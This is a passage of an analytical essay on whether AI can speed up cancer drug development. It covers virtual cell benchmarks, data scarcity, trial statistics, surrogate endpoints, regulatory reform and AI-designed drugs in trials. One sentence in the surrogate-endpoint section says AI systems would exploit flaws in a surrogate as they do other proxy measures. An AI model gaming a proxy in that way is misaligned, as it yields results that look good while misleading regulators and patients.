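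Researchers train and test these models on experiments that turn genes up or down in laboratory cells and measure how active the other genes become. Biologists call turning a gene up or down a perturbation. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. That is far too many to test, so good predictions would be valuable.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models. Five were foundation models, which developers train on a large general dataset, here measurements of millions of single cells, and then adapt to particular tasks. The first test used an experiment on human leukaemia cells in which researchers increased the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. Each model learned from all the single-gene results and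 half of the pair results, then predicted the other half.

The study compared the models with two formulas. One predicts that nothing changes, and the other adds up the effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the second formula predicts a sixfold rise. The error was the overall distance between predicted and measured activity for the 1,000 most active genes. Every AI model had a substantially larger error than the formula that adds the effects.

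The adding formula can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. A researcher looking for a drug combination would want to know about these cases. In the full data, 5,035 of 124,000 measurements (4%) showed an interaction. None of the AI models found them better than the formula that predicts no change.

In further tests, AI models predicted the effects of turning down genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. None consistently beat the simplest baseline, which predicts the average of all the training results for every gene.

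Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to check the code, so careless use of the models probably doesn't explain the result. They used only four datasets, but other groups got similar results with different ones. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple method did better than deep learning, though they work at the drug company Pfizer, which would gain from models that worked. In *Systema*, which covered ten datasets and five cell lines, simple averages did about as well as three established models.

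The pattern has continued in 2026. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* compared a simple correction with four deep learning models on four datasets. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) describes COMPASS, a linear method that predicts responses in cell types absent from its training data better than three deep learning models, including State, a major 2025 release.

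The choice of error measure explains part of this. Suppose turning down a gene strongly affects 20 genes out of 1,000. A formula that predicts no change is right about the other 980, and may score better than a model that identifies the 20 but makes small mistakes about the rest. *VCBench* (2026) notes that measures designed around the specific effects of each perturbation can favour deep learning, and that simple methods can match the overall pattern while making large errors about which genes change. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

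Still, the models also did badly on a test closer to what drug developers need. Someone looking for a drug target starts with a diseased cell and asks which gene to change. *How Far Can Linear Go?* reports that GEARS and scGPT, two of the best-known models, performed close to chance on a benchmark of this reverse problem.

For forecasting, the most useful finding is that the kind of data matters. Virtual cell models had plenty of data, but most of it described undisturbed cells rather than how cells respond to change. In the 2025 tests, a model first trained on millions of undisturbed cells did little better than one that started from random numbers. The best method was a simple linear model first trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* also supports this, because a model trained on many pooled perturbation experiments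 outperformed older systems, although the simplest method it was compared with was the no-change formula.

### The argument that cancer research lacks data, not intelligence

The physician Emilia Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that AI excels at problems with complete rules or plentiful data, and that biology has neither. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so she has a reason to doubt AI's benefits. But people without that reason, including biotech founders who use AI, make much the same argument.

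In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky says that AlphaFold owed as much to data as to AI, and that cancer has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. One reason is that doctors see a tumour only occasionally. A biopsy takes a small sample from one place at one time, and the tumour keeps changing. Doctors who want to know why a drug stopped working may have one sample from before treatment and perhaps one from after.

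Laboratory instruments usually have to break a cell open to measure what is in it, so researchers usually can't measure the same cell before and after a drug. Instead, they compare treated cells with untreated ones and infer the change from the difference, which is hard when the cells differed to begin with.

Hospitals have long records for millions of patients, but staff wrote them to treat people and send bills. Important details are missing, or are stored in notebooks and on old disks. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says researchers have "piles and piles of data" and don't know whether anyone can clean it up.

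The most important data, on how patients respond to drugs, are very scarce. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government project, mapped the genes of tumours from about 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Turbine's *The Patient Prediction Puzzle* found only about 800 cases in it that were complete enough for learning drug response. Spread evenly, that would be about 24 patients per cancer type, before separating them by drug. Turbine sells computer simulations of cells, so it benefits from saying that patient data are scarce, but the atlas is public, so anyone can check the count.

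Even complete records would have the same weakness as the millions of undisturbed cells. They show what happened to each patient on the treatment the doctor chose, but not what would have happened on another. Doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to the patients they think can stand them, so these patients may live longer for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Randomised trials avoid this problem, which is why a few hundred patients in a trial can be more informative than many thousands of records.

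IBM's Watson for Oncology shows what can go wrong when developers replace missing data with invented data. Applied Symbiotic Intelligence's *Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer. Discipline Might* recounts that one or two doctors at a New York hospital invented patients for each type of cancer, and Watson learned which treatments those doctors preferred. In one case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding.

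Javorsky's other argument is weaker. She says that the world already has more brilliant scientists than laboratories can support, and that the number of new drugs stayed flat even though medical knowledge went from doubling every 50 years in the 1950s to doubling every 73 days by 2020. The 73-day figure was a 2011 projection, and more papers do not mean more intelligence, just as von Eschenbach's million papers did not mean progress towards a cure. If anything, a literature too large for any person to read is a reason to expect help from a machine that can read it.

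AlphaFold doesn't entirely support her view either. It needed the archive, but about a hundred research groups had access to it and only one solved the problem, so the field lacked good methods in 2018.

### Weather forecasting had both

Javorsky accepts that AI can speed up physics, where scientists know the rules. Weather forecasting is a good comparison because meteorologists have both rules and data. They have equations for how air, heat and moisture move, and have solved them on computers since 1950. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere every day without disturbing it.

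The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combined the old measurements with its simulator to produce an hourly record of the whole atmosphere back to 1940. The simulator's equations filled the gaps where nobody had taken a measurement. In 2023 DeepMind trained a model called GraphCast on 39 years of this record. It could forecast ten days ahead in under a minute, and it beat the Centre's best conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures compared. Stanford HAI reports that the Centre now uses AI forecasts in its daily work and that another model, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in less than four minutes.

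Cancer researchers have no equations that could fill in what happened to a tumour between two biopsies. They also learn from their mistakes more slowly than weather forecasters, who can check a forecast the next day. And every patient's tumour is different, whereas forecasters study the same atmosphere every day.

Equations seem to matter less than data, though. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with strong data infrastructure rather than the most sophisticated mathematical models. In protein folding, for example, physicists could write down the forces between atoms long before AlphaFold, but simulating them took too much computing for most proteins, and learning from measured structures worked better. Mathematics is the exception, since Lean's rules are exact and take little computing to apply.

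Some things can't be predicted even with data and equations. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that detailed weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, and more intelligence would not extend that limit much. Nobody knows whether there is a similar limit on predicting tumours.

### Ways around the missing data

People who expect more from AI reply that intelligence can help fix a shortage of data, partly by choosing better experiments. Suppose one drug combination in 1,000 works in laboratory cells. A researcher who tests combinations at random needs about 1,000 experiments to find one that works. If an AI system picks candidates of which one in 50 works, she needs about 50, and her laboratory makes discoveries 20 times as fast. This could matter a great deal early in drug development. Transformer, which is sceptical of the cancer forecasts, agrees that AI could improve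 most researchers' choice of experiments.

Whether AI systems can choose that well is uncertain. The virtual cell models could not pick out the 4% of measurements in which genes interacted. A general system that reasons from the literature might do better, because it would use knowledge missing from the cell data.

A second reply is that automated laboratories can make the data. This has already worked for cells. The Tahoe-100M dataset, released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with more than 1,000 drugs. Virtual cell models lacked this kind of perturbation data, so their poor results so far may not last. Biotech investor Jory Bell told Transformer that he now favours firms that have found a way to create a dataset where none exists.

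Robots are less useful for studying animals and people. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotech company NewLimit, thinks they still do poorly at laboratory work that requires many small decisions by touch and sight, such as handling newborn mice. Even perfect robots could not shorten the time needed to measure the result he most wants, how long a primate lives. Cells in a dish grow quickly, but they have no immune system, blood supply or other organs, so a model that predicts their behavior perfectly may still make wrong predictions about patients.

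The third reply is that large cancer datasets exist and few people use them well. Javorsky said the United States doesn't even have a national data commons for cancer. Applied Symbiotic Intelligence, a newsletter by the founder of an AI company, points out that the National Cancer Institute runs one with more than 42 million files. But the files come from 139,000 patients and other subjects, about 300 files each, and the number of subjects limits what a system can learn about differences between people. The newsletter's better point is that cancer has no regular public contest like CASP, where teams could predict, say, which patients in an unpublished trial will respond and have their predictions checked against the results. Setting one up would cost little compared with a trial.

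Existing data may already be enough for narrower goals. Mammogram-reading systems work well, as Javorsky says, because hospitals hold many images paired with the eventual diagnosis. A cancer researcher commenting on *cancer has a surprising amount of detail* argued that a system which reads ordinary microscope slides and improves patients' survival is worth using before anyone understands why it works. Doctors used thalidomide-type drugs against myeloma for years without that understanding. Trey Ideker, a cancer biologist in San Diego, told Fortune (2025) that he expects AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. He expects designing new drugs for tumours that resist all existing treatments to take longer, and would like policymakers to connect the new computers to hospital data first.

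The data argument also holds only if AI must learn about cancer from a large dataset, as AlphaFold learned about folding. Doctors have found some very effective treatments with much less data. Pinkel's successful leukaemia study had 35 children, and the 1977 study that showed what cisplatin-based treatment could do for testicular cancer reported on 47 men. A few dozen patients can be enough to show that a treatment works very well. An AI system that could reason from published biology to such a treatment would not need a Cancer Data Bank, but it would need those few dozen patients, and months or years to see how they fared.

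## Steps that cannot be hurried

Treating even a few dozen patients and waiting to see how they fare is a serial step, meaning it must follow another step and takes a largely fixed time no matter how many researchers or machines work on it. Adding chemists may speed up the search for a drug, but doctors still have to wait two years to learn whether a patient will live that long.

### Amodei's compressed century

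Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest case that AI could transform medicine despite such steps. Amodei, who worked in biology before he built AI systems, also makes the point his critics raise, that experiments on mice and trials in patients take time.

Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. He asks how much a particular task would benefit from more intelligence, and how soon.

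He names five things that can limit the answer. Cells, animals and machinery run at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits, including the rules for clinical trials, restrict what people can do. Nobody can get around the laws of physics. In biology he expects speed, data and complexity to matter most, and human rules to become important once trials begin. He also expects intelligence to loosen some of these limits over time, for example by finding cell experiments that can replace slower ones in animals.

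His case for a large speed-up starts from how he thinks biology advances, with about one major discovery a year driving more than half of all progress. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and his examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. A small number of scientists make them, often the same people several times, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because researchers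 have to learn from one experiment before they design the next.

The CRISPR example is less clear than he makes it. Biologists did not notice until 2005 that the odd stretches of bacterial DNA matched the DNA of viruses, and they needed the large sequence databases of that time to see the match. Some of the 25 years therefore went into collecting data, and a cleverer biologist in 1990 might not have made the discovery.

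For cancer, Amodei thinks that falls of "95% or more in both mortality and incidence" are possible, though he says cancer is probably the hardest of the major diseases to eliminate and some rare kinds may persist. He reasons that cancer death rates have been falling about 2% a year, so human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But at that rate, mortality would fall 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall 95%. At the American average since 1991, roughly 1.3% a year, it would take nearly 230 years. Much of that decline also came from people giving up smoking, which is a one-time gain. So to reach 95%, AI would have to deliver more than a century of progress at the recent pace. A 95% fall in incidence is harder still, since incidence has fallen much less than mortality.

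In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. Adding the 5 to 10 years from his earlier essay gives a date between 2032 and 2038, so his remark to investors in November, "less than a decade", roughly fits his earlier argument.

### Why faster design saves so little time

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula that now bears his name applies to any process with a slow part:

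speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps being accelerated, and s is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 for design and laboratory work and 7 for trials and review. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, that stage takes six months and the total falls to 7.5 years, a speed-up of 1.6. If the first stage took no time at all, the drug would still take seven years, a speed-up of 1.7.

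| Design | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1 |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 |
| No time | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 3 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 |

Excellent cancer drugs have come close to the 3.5 years in the fourth row. Imatinib went from its first patient to approval in just under three years (1998 to 2001), and daraxonrasib, the RAS drug, took about four. The one-year figure in the last row comes from Amodei. Two people who agree about how good AI will be at designing drugs could still differ fivefold in their estimates of the speed-up if one expects trials to take seven years and the other expects one.

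The formula describes the wait for a single drug. It doesn't limit how many drugs can go through trials at the same time, and Amodei relies heavily on this. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all, patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs a year, but the first of them would not arrive much sooner.

Running trials side by side doesn't help, though, when one has to build on another. Donald Pinkel needed five successive studies to cure half of his leukaemia patients, changing the treatment each time in response to what had gone wrong. A decade has room for two rounds of design and testing if each takes four years, or six if each takes 18 months. Amodei expects drugs to need "a few tries", which is compatible with his timeline only if he is right that each try can take about a year.

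Hospitals may not be able to test ten times as many drugs either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the supply of trial volunteers is limited, and that slow recruitment already delays many trials or ends them early. Precision medicine could make recruitment harder. A trial of a drug for everyone with lung cancer can recruit in any large hospital, but a trial of a drug for the 1% of patients with one particular mutation must draw on a hundred times as many patients to find the same number of participants. But fewer than one in ten American cancer patients now joins a treatment trial, so trials could recruit more people if the drugs are good enough to attract them.

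### Better drugs need smaller trials

Amodei responds to the bottleneck with a good statistical argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and doctors need a large study to tell that gain from chance.

The usual measure of how well a drug extends life is the hazard ratio (HR), the death rate among patients on the drug divided by the death rate among patients on the comparator. An HR of 0.7 means that at any given time, patients on the drug are 30% less likely to die. If a trial assigns half its patients to each treatment, the number of deaths it must observe is about

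deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 31.4 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real (80% power), and a useless drug should have only a 5% chance of producing a difference this convincing in either direction (the two-sided 5% level). Stricter conventions would raise the number.

A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.85 needs 1,189 deaths to detect the effect. The number falls to 247 at a hazard ratio of 0.7, and to 38 at 0.4, the result for daraxonrasib in pancreatic cancer. Doubling the logarithm of the hazard ratio divides the required number of deaths by four.

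The time it takes for the deaths to occur depends on the disease. The table shows this time for a trial of 500 patients, assuming that everyone joins on the first day, death rates stay constant and the drug works immediately.

| Median survival on the existing treatment | Wait if HR is 0.7 | Wait if HR is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 10 years | Nearly 12 years | 20 months |

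Amodei's argument is therefore strong for very good drugs against quickly fatal cancers. In those trials, recruiting the patients would take longer than waiting for the result. Even for a slow cancer, the better drug shortens an impractical 12-year trial to less than two years.

Real trials gain less than this, partly because nobody knows the hazard ratio in advance. The daraxonrasib trial enrolled 500 patients, far more than it turned out to need, because its designers had to allow for a smaller benefit. Statisticians can recover some of the time by checking the data partway through and stopping the trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. The assumption that the drug works immediately can also be wrong, as it was for the melanoma vaccine.

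Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which went through trials and approval in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But those trials were unusually easy to finish because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 people, had counted 170 cases within four months of starting its main phase, 162 of them in the placebo group. For most cancers, a trial would take longer to give a clear result, however good the drug.

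Better drugs would also fail less often. About 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach patients. If AI raised this to 40%, ten programmes would yield four drugs instead of one, for about the same money and number of volunteers. It could also save a lot of time in diseases that few groups work on, where each group tries a new idea only after the last has failed. Such a group fails an average of nine times before it succeeds at a 10% success rate, and 1.5 times at 40%. If each failure takes four years, the expected delay drops from 36 years to 6. Companies usually run several programmes at once, so the real saving would be smaller, but for a neglected cancer it could be larger than anything in the table of speed-ups.

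Earlier improvements in drug design did not produce this benefit. Tomašev and colleagues describe Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubled every nine years even as computers and automated screening improved. One reason is that each new drug has to beat the ones doctors already have. The trend seems to have stopped around 2010, and today's AI is much more capable than those earlier tools, but the history shows that finding molecules faster need not lead to better medicines.

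### The endpoint still takes time

Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* responds to Amodei's comment to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials of better drugs might take a year. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for more and faster trials, so she has no wish to defend the present system. She thinks Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes to run. A company that is certain its drug works must still recruit patients, treat them and wait for the endpoint.

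Her main example is osteoporosis, the thinning of bones in older people. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. By Amodei's reasoning this should be an easy area, but a trial has to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even among people at high risk. A trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

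The example shows that a high success rate alone doesn't shorten trials, but it is weaker evidence about drugs with very large effects. Osteoporosis patients already have several fairly good treatments, so a new drug must improve on those, and the improvement is usually modest.

Cancer also supports Amodei's argument better than osteoporosis does. Teslo herself says companies can measure results relatively quickly in cancer, and she expects investment to go there while slower fields such as ageing lag behind. Her objection applies most strongly to early cancers and to prevention.

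Amodei's forecast relies heavily on prevention, since a 95% fall in incidence means that people mostly stop getting cancer. He is particularly excited about drugs that would destroy tumours very early. Suppose such a drug halves the risk of a cancer that is diagnosed in 4 of every 10,000 older people each year. By the same formula, researchers need to see 66 cases. A trial of 10,000 people would produce about three cases a year, so it would last 22 years. A trial of 100,000 would take a little over two years, but only if the drug worked at once. A drug that stops tumours from starting would not help people whose tumours had already started, and they would account for most of the cases diagnosed in the first few years. Healthy volunteers will also accept far fewer side effects than dying patients.

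Regulators approved the vaccine against human papillomavirus in 2006 because it prevented abnormal growths in the cervix that can turn into cancer. Researchers needed well over a decade more to show that it prevented most cervical cancers in the population. If regulators had waited for that evidence, a generation of girls would have missed the vaccine.

### Surrogate endpoints

Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogate endpoints like those growths in the cervix, and surrogates already affect investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer drug research, which found that the FDA relied on surrogates for about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Surrogates probably explain only part of the gap in investment,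 because doctors can also sample blood cancers easily and many of these cancers respond well to drugs.

Approving a surrogate is slow. The myeloma researchers had to pool years of old trials, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. She blames institutions rather than science for the delay. Different companies held the data, and nobody had much reason to pay for the analysis, because every competitor can use a surrogate once regulators accept it.

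AI could help by finding patterns across old trials that predict who will live longer. But Transformer notes that AI would need data from trials that run at today's pace to validate the biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) that would make trials faster. This limits new surrogates more than old ones, since AI could immediately analyze data from trials that finished years ago, if companies agreed to share them.

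A surrogate can also be wrong. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it had roughly doubled the time before tumours grew. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Sotorasib was a similar case. AI systems would exploit flaws in a surrogate, as they do with other proxy measures, so regulators who rely more on surrogates will also need to check more often whether patients live longer.

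### Changing the rules

In his June 2026 essay on what regulators should do, Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe. He attributes part of this to rules based on the assumption that most drugs don't work and many are unsafe. If AI leads to agencies receiving far more candidates, and better ones, he expects them to "jam or overload" the system.

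He asks regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of certain experiments, so that companies could use the methods as soon as they work. He suggests using AI to predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, predict toxicity so that companies need not test drugs on several animal species, choose doses more accurately, and develop surrogate endpoints. He also wants a faster route for treatments that "work really well out of the blue", while acknowledging that nobody wants snake oil or widespread injuries. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, asked for streamlined approvals, Transformer reports.

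Setting standards in advance is the most sensible of these proposals, because little effort is wasted if the AI methods never work. Some of the methods are a long way off. Virtual cell models have performed poorly, which suggests that predicting toxicity in a whole person will be difficult, and a wrong prediction could injure volunteers.

Another of his proposals, synthetic control arms, would compare patients on the new drug with the records of earlier patients instead of with a group in the same trial. This roughly halves the number of people a trial must recruit. But the two sets of patients may differ, so the result can easily be wrong by 10 or 20%. An error that size doesn't matter for a drug as good as cisplatin in testicular cancer, where nobody needed a comparison group to see that men were surviving. It would ruin a trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.85, because the error could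 be as large as the drug's effect. So this reform, like the others, would help excellent drugs most, and it could let ineffective ones through if regulators applied it to everything.

Teslo would instead start with the small early trials where researchers learn how a drug behaves in people. In Australia, a hospital ethics committee approves most such trials and the company notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop them. In the United States, an ethics board and the FDA both review the plans. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian trials begin about twice as fast. Unlike Amodei's list, her proposal would help whether or not the AI is already good, because faster early trials would also produce the human data that AI systems need.

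Anthropic has its own drug programmes and would profit from faster approval, so its chief executive's proposals should be examined carefully, though Teslo reaches some of the same conclusions without that financial interest. Neither set of reforms seems close to adoption. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders had made it uncertain how quickly the agency would carry out its AI strategy.

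### AI-designed drugs in trials

Companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people for several years, so there is now some evidence on which steps AI has shortened. Fortune (2025) reported that investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that use AI to develop drugs, and that 75 of their drugs or vaccines had entered trials. None had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which gives sources for each candidate.

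*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a 2024 paper by consultants at Boston Consulting Group, gives the first count of successes among AI-discovered drugs. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded (88%), and of the ten that had finished phase 2, four did (40%). The FDA's rough figures for all drugs are 70% in phase 1 and 33% in phase 2. If AI-discovered drugs did as well as others in phase 3, about 20% would get through all three phases, perhaps twice the usual rate.

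Ten drugs are too few to support that conclusion. With four successes in ten, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is firmer, but phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug. It suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that behave well in the body, which is a real gain, but it doesn't show whether AI helps them choose what the molecule should do. In July 2026 PharmaVoice, a trade publication, still described the same pattern, an advantage in phase 1 that may not last into phase 2.

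Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and Takeda is developing it. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. Chu's *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* reported in June that the drug also beat an existing pill that blocks the same protein. The FDA should decide by the middle of March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

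Whether this counts as a success for AI depends on what one means by an AI drug. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and it chose a protein that other companies were already targeting. Its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

Zasocitinib is also a good test of Amodei's argument about trials, because its effect is very large and the endpoint takes only 16 weeks. A trial of about 30 people would probably have been enough to show that it beats a placebo. But Takeda's phase 3 data cover nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and the decision will come about seven years after Nimbus found the compound. Part of the reason is safety. A company must treat about 3,000 people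 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. Regulators insist on this much safety data for psoriasis, where patients may take a pill for decades. They accept far less for a cancer that kills within a year, so those drugs can move faster.

Rentosertib has a better claim to be an AI drug. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but each dose group had fewer than 20 patients.

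Dosing in the phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will be treated for a year, and results are expected in October 2029, according to the registry. By then the drug will have been in human trials for about eight years, since late 2021, which is no shorter than usual. Insilico says it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for development, compared with two and a half to four years across the industry. Cutting two years from a 12-year development process would make it 1.2 times as fast.

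Generate Biomedicines is testing an asthma antibody, GB-0895, in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. It used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

The cancer drugs are mostly at earlier stages. Recursion, one of the oldest companies in the field, took under 18 months to go from a new target to REC-1245, a candidate for solid tumours and lymphoma. Its chief executive told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that this was nearly twice the industry's speed. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA gave Fast Track status in July 2026 to Insilico's drug for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. This status brings more frequent meetings with the regulator and is not a judgement that the drug works.

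Recursion's REC-4881 may be more relevant to preventing cancer. It treats an inherited condition in which people grow hundreds or thousands of polyps in the bowel, some of which become cancerous if surgeons don't intervene. In an early trial, the polyps shrank by a median of 43% in three months. Takeda made the molecule, and Recursion's AI suggested the new use. Finding a second use for a drug people have already taken can avoid much of the early work, so AI might save more time this way than by inventing new molecules. But polyps are again a surrogate, and nobody yet knows how many cancers the drug prevents.

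Some early candidates failed in ordinary ways. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reported that Exscientia had wound down the trial of its cancer drug EXS-21546 and that BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug had missed its goal. Later, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past phase 1, and Recursion dropped several programmes. About nine in ten drugs fail anyway, so these cases show only that drugs developed with AI can fail too.

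Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines. In January 2025 he said it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. It did not, and a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. The delay happened in the design stage, which AI is supposed to shorten most, though it is short by industry standards and the company may have chosen difficult targets. Even if it meets the new date, the company will have taken about five years to reach its first patient, while Hassabis has suggested that AI could cut all of drug development to months or weeks.

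## How accurately cancer researchers predict results

Hassabis's dates are forecasts about a whole company's work. Cancer researchers often make smaller forecasts, such as whether a mouse experiment is sound or whether a drug will help patients, but they seldom write them down as probabilities that can be scored. Most of the exceptions come from a group at McGill University in Montreal led by the ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman. The group asks researchers for probabilities before the results are in and computes Brier scores afterwards.

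### Whether mouse experiments would repeat

In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, independent laboratories repeated experiments from prominent papers. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) reports forecasts by 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees for the first six repeats, all in mice. The forecasters gave one probability that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect and another that the effect would match the size of the original.

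On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would find a significant effect and a 50% chance that it would reproduce the original effect size. Results were available for five of the six repeats by the time of publication, and none succeeded on either measure. The forecasts of significance had a mean Brier score of 0.55, where lower is better and forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Only 4% of the researchers scored better than 0.25.

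Specialist knowledge did not help. Benjamin and his co-authors had recruited many of the researchers because their own work was close to one of the six experiments. On significance, researchers scored 0.61 for the experiments closest to their work and 0.52 for the others, though a gap that small could be chance. Those who said they were more confident did worse. Researchers with a higher h-index did somewhat better. (An h-index of 25 means that a researcher has 25 papers with at least 25 citations each.)

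Researchers with high h-indices gave lower forecasts, which scored better because all five repeats failed. But someone who always predicts failure would have scored a perfect 0, so the study can't show whether these researchers were better at telling sound experiments from unsound ones or were simply more pessimistic.

The first five repeats also made the forecasters look worse than they were. *Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) called the early results "mixed", and critics argued that two of the repeats were uninterpretable. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results. The project completed only 50 of 193 planned experiments, partly because original methods, data or materials were missing. Of the 97 positive effects that could be compared numerically, 43% were significant in the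 same direction when repeated. A forecaster who had given each effect a 75% chance of replicating this way would have scored about 0.35, still worse than 0.25 but much better than 0.55.

The researchers' forecasts about effect size were worse than their score of 0.26 suggests. Only 3 of the 97 effects were as large as in the original paper, and the median effect was 85% smaller. The researchers got that score mainly because so many of their forecasts were close to 50%.

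The researchers could have made better forecasts by looking at the results from two drug companies that had tried, years earlier, to repeat promising academic studies in their own laboratories. Bayer succeeded with 25% of the studies it tried and Amgen with 11%. These efforts were small and secretive, but they were the closest thing to a base rate, and few forecasts were near those figures.

### Whether clinical trials would succeed

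For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the doctors and scientists leading 4,443 trials shortly after the trials were registered, and 740 replied. Each estimated how likely their trial was to show a significant benefit on its main endpoint, to recruit all its planned patients, and to finish on time.

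| What trial leaders forecast | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

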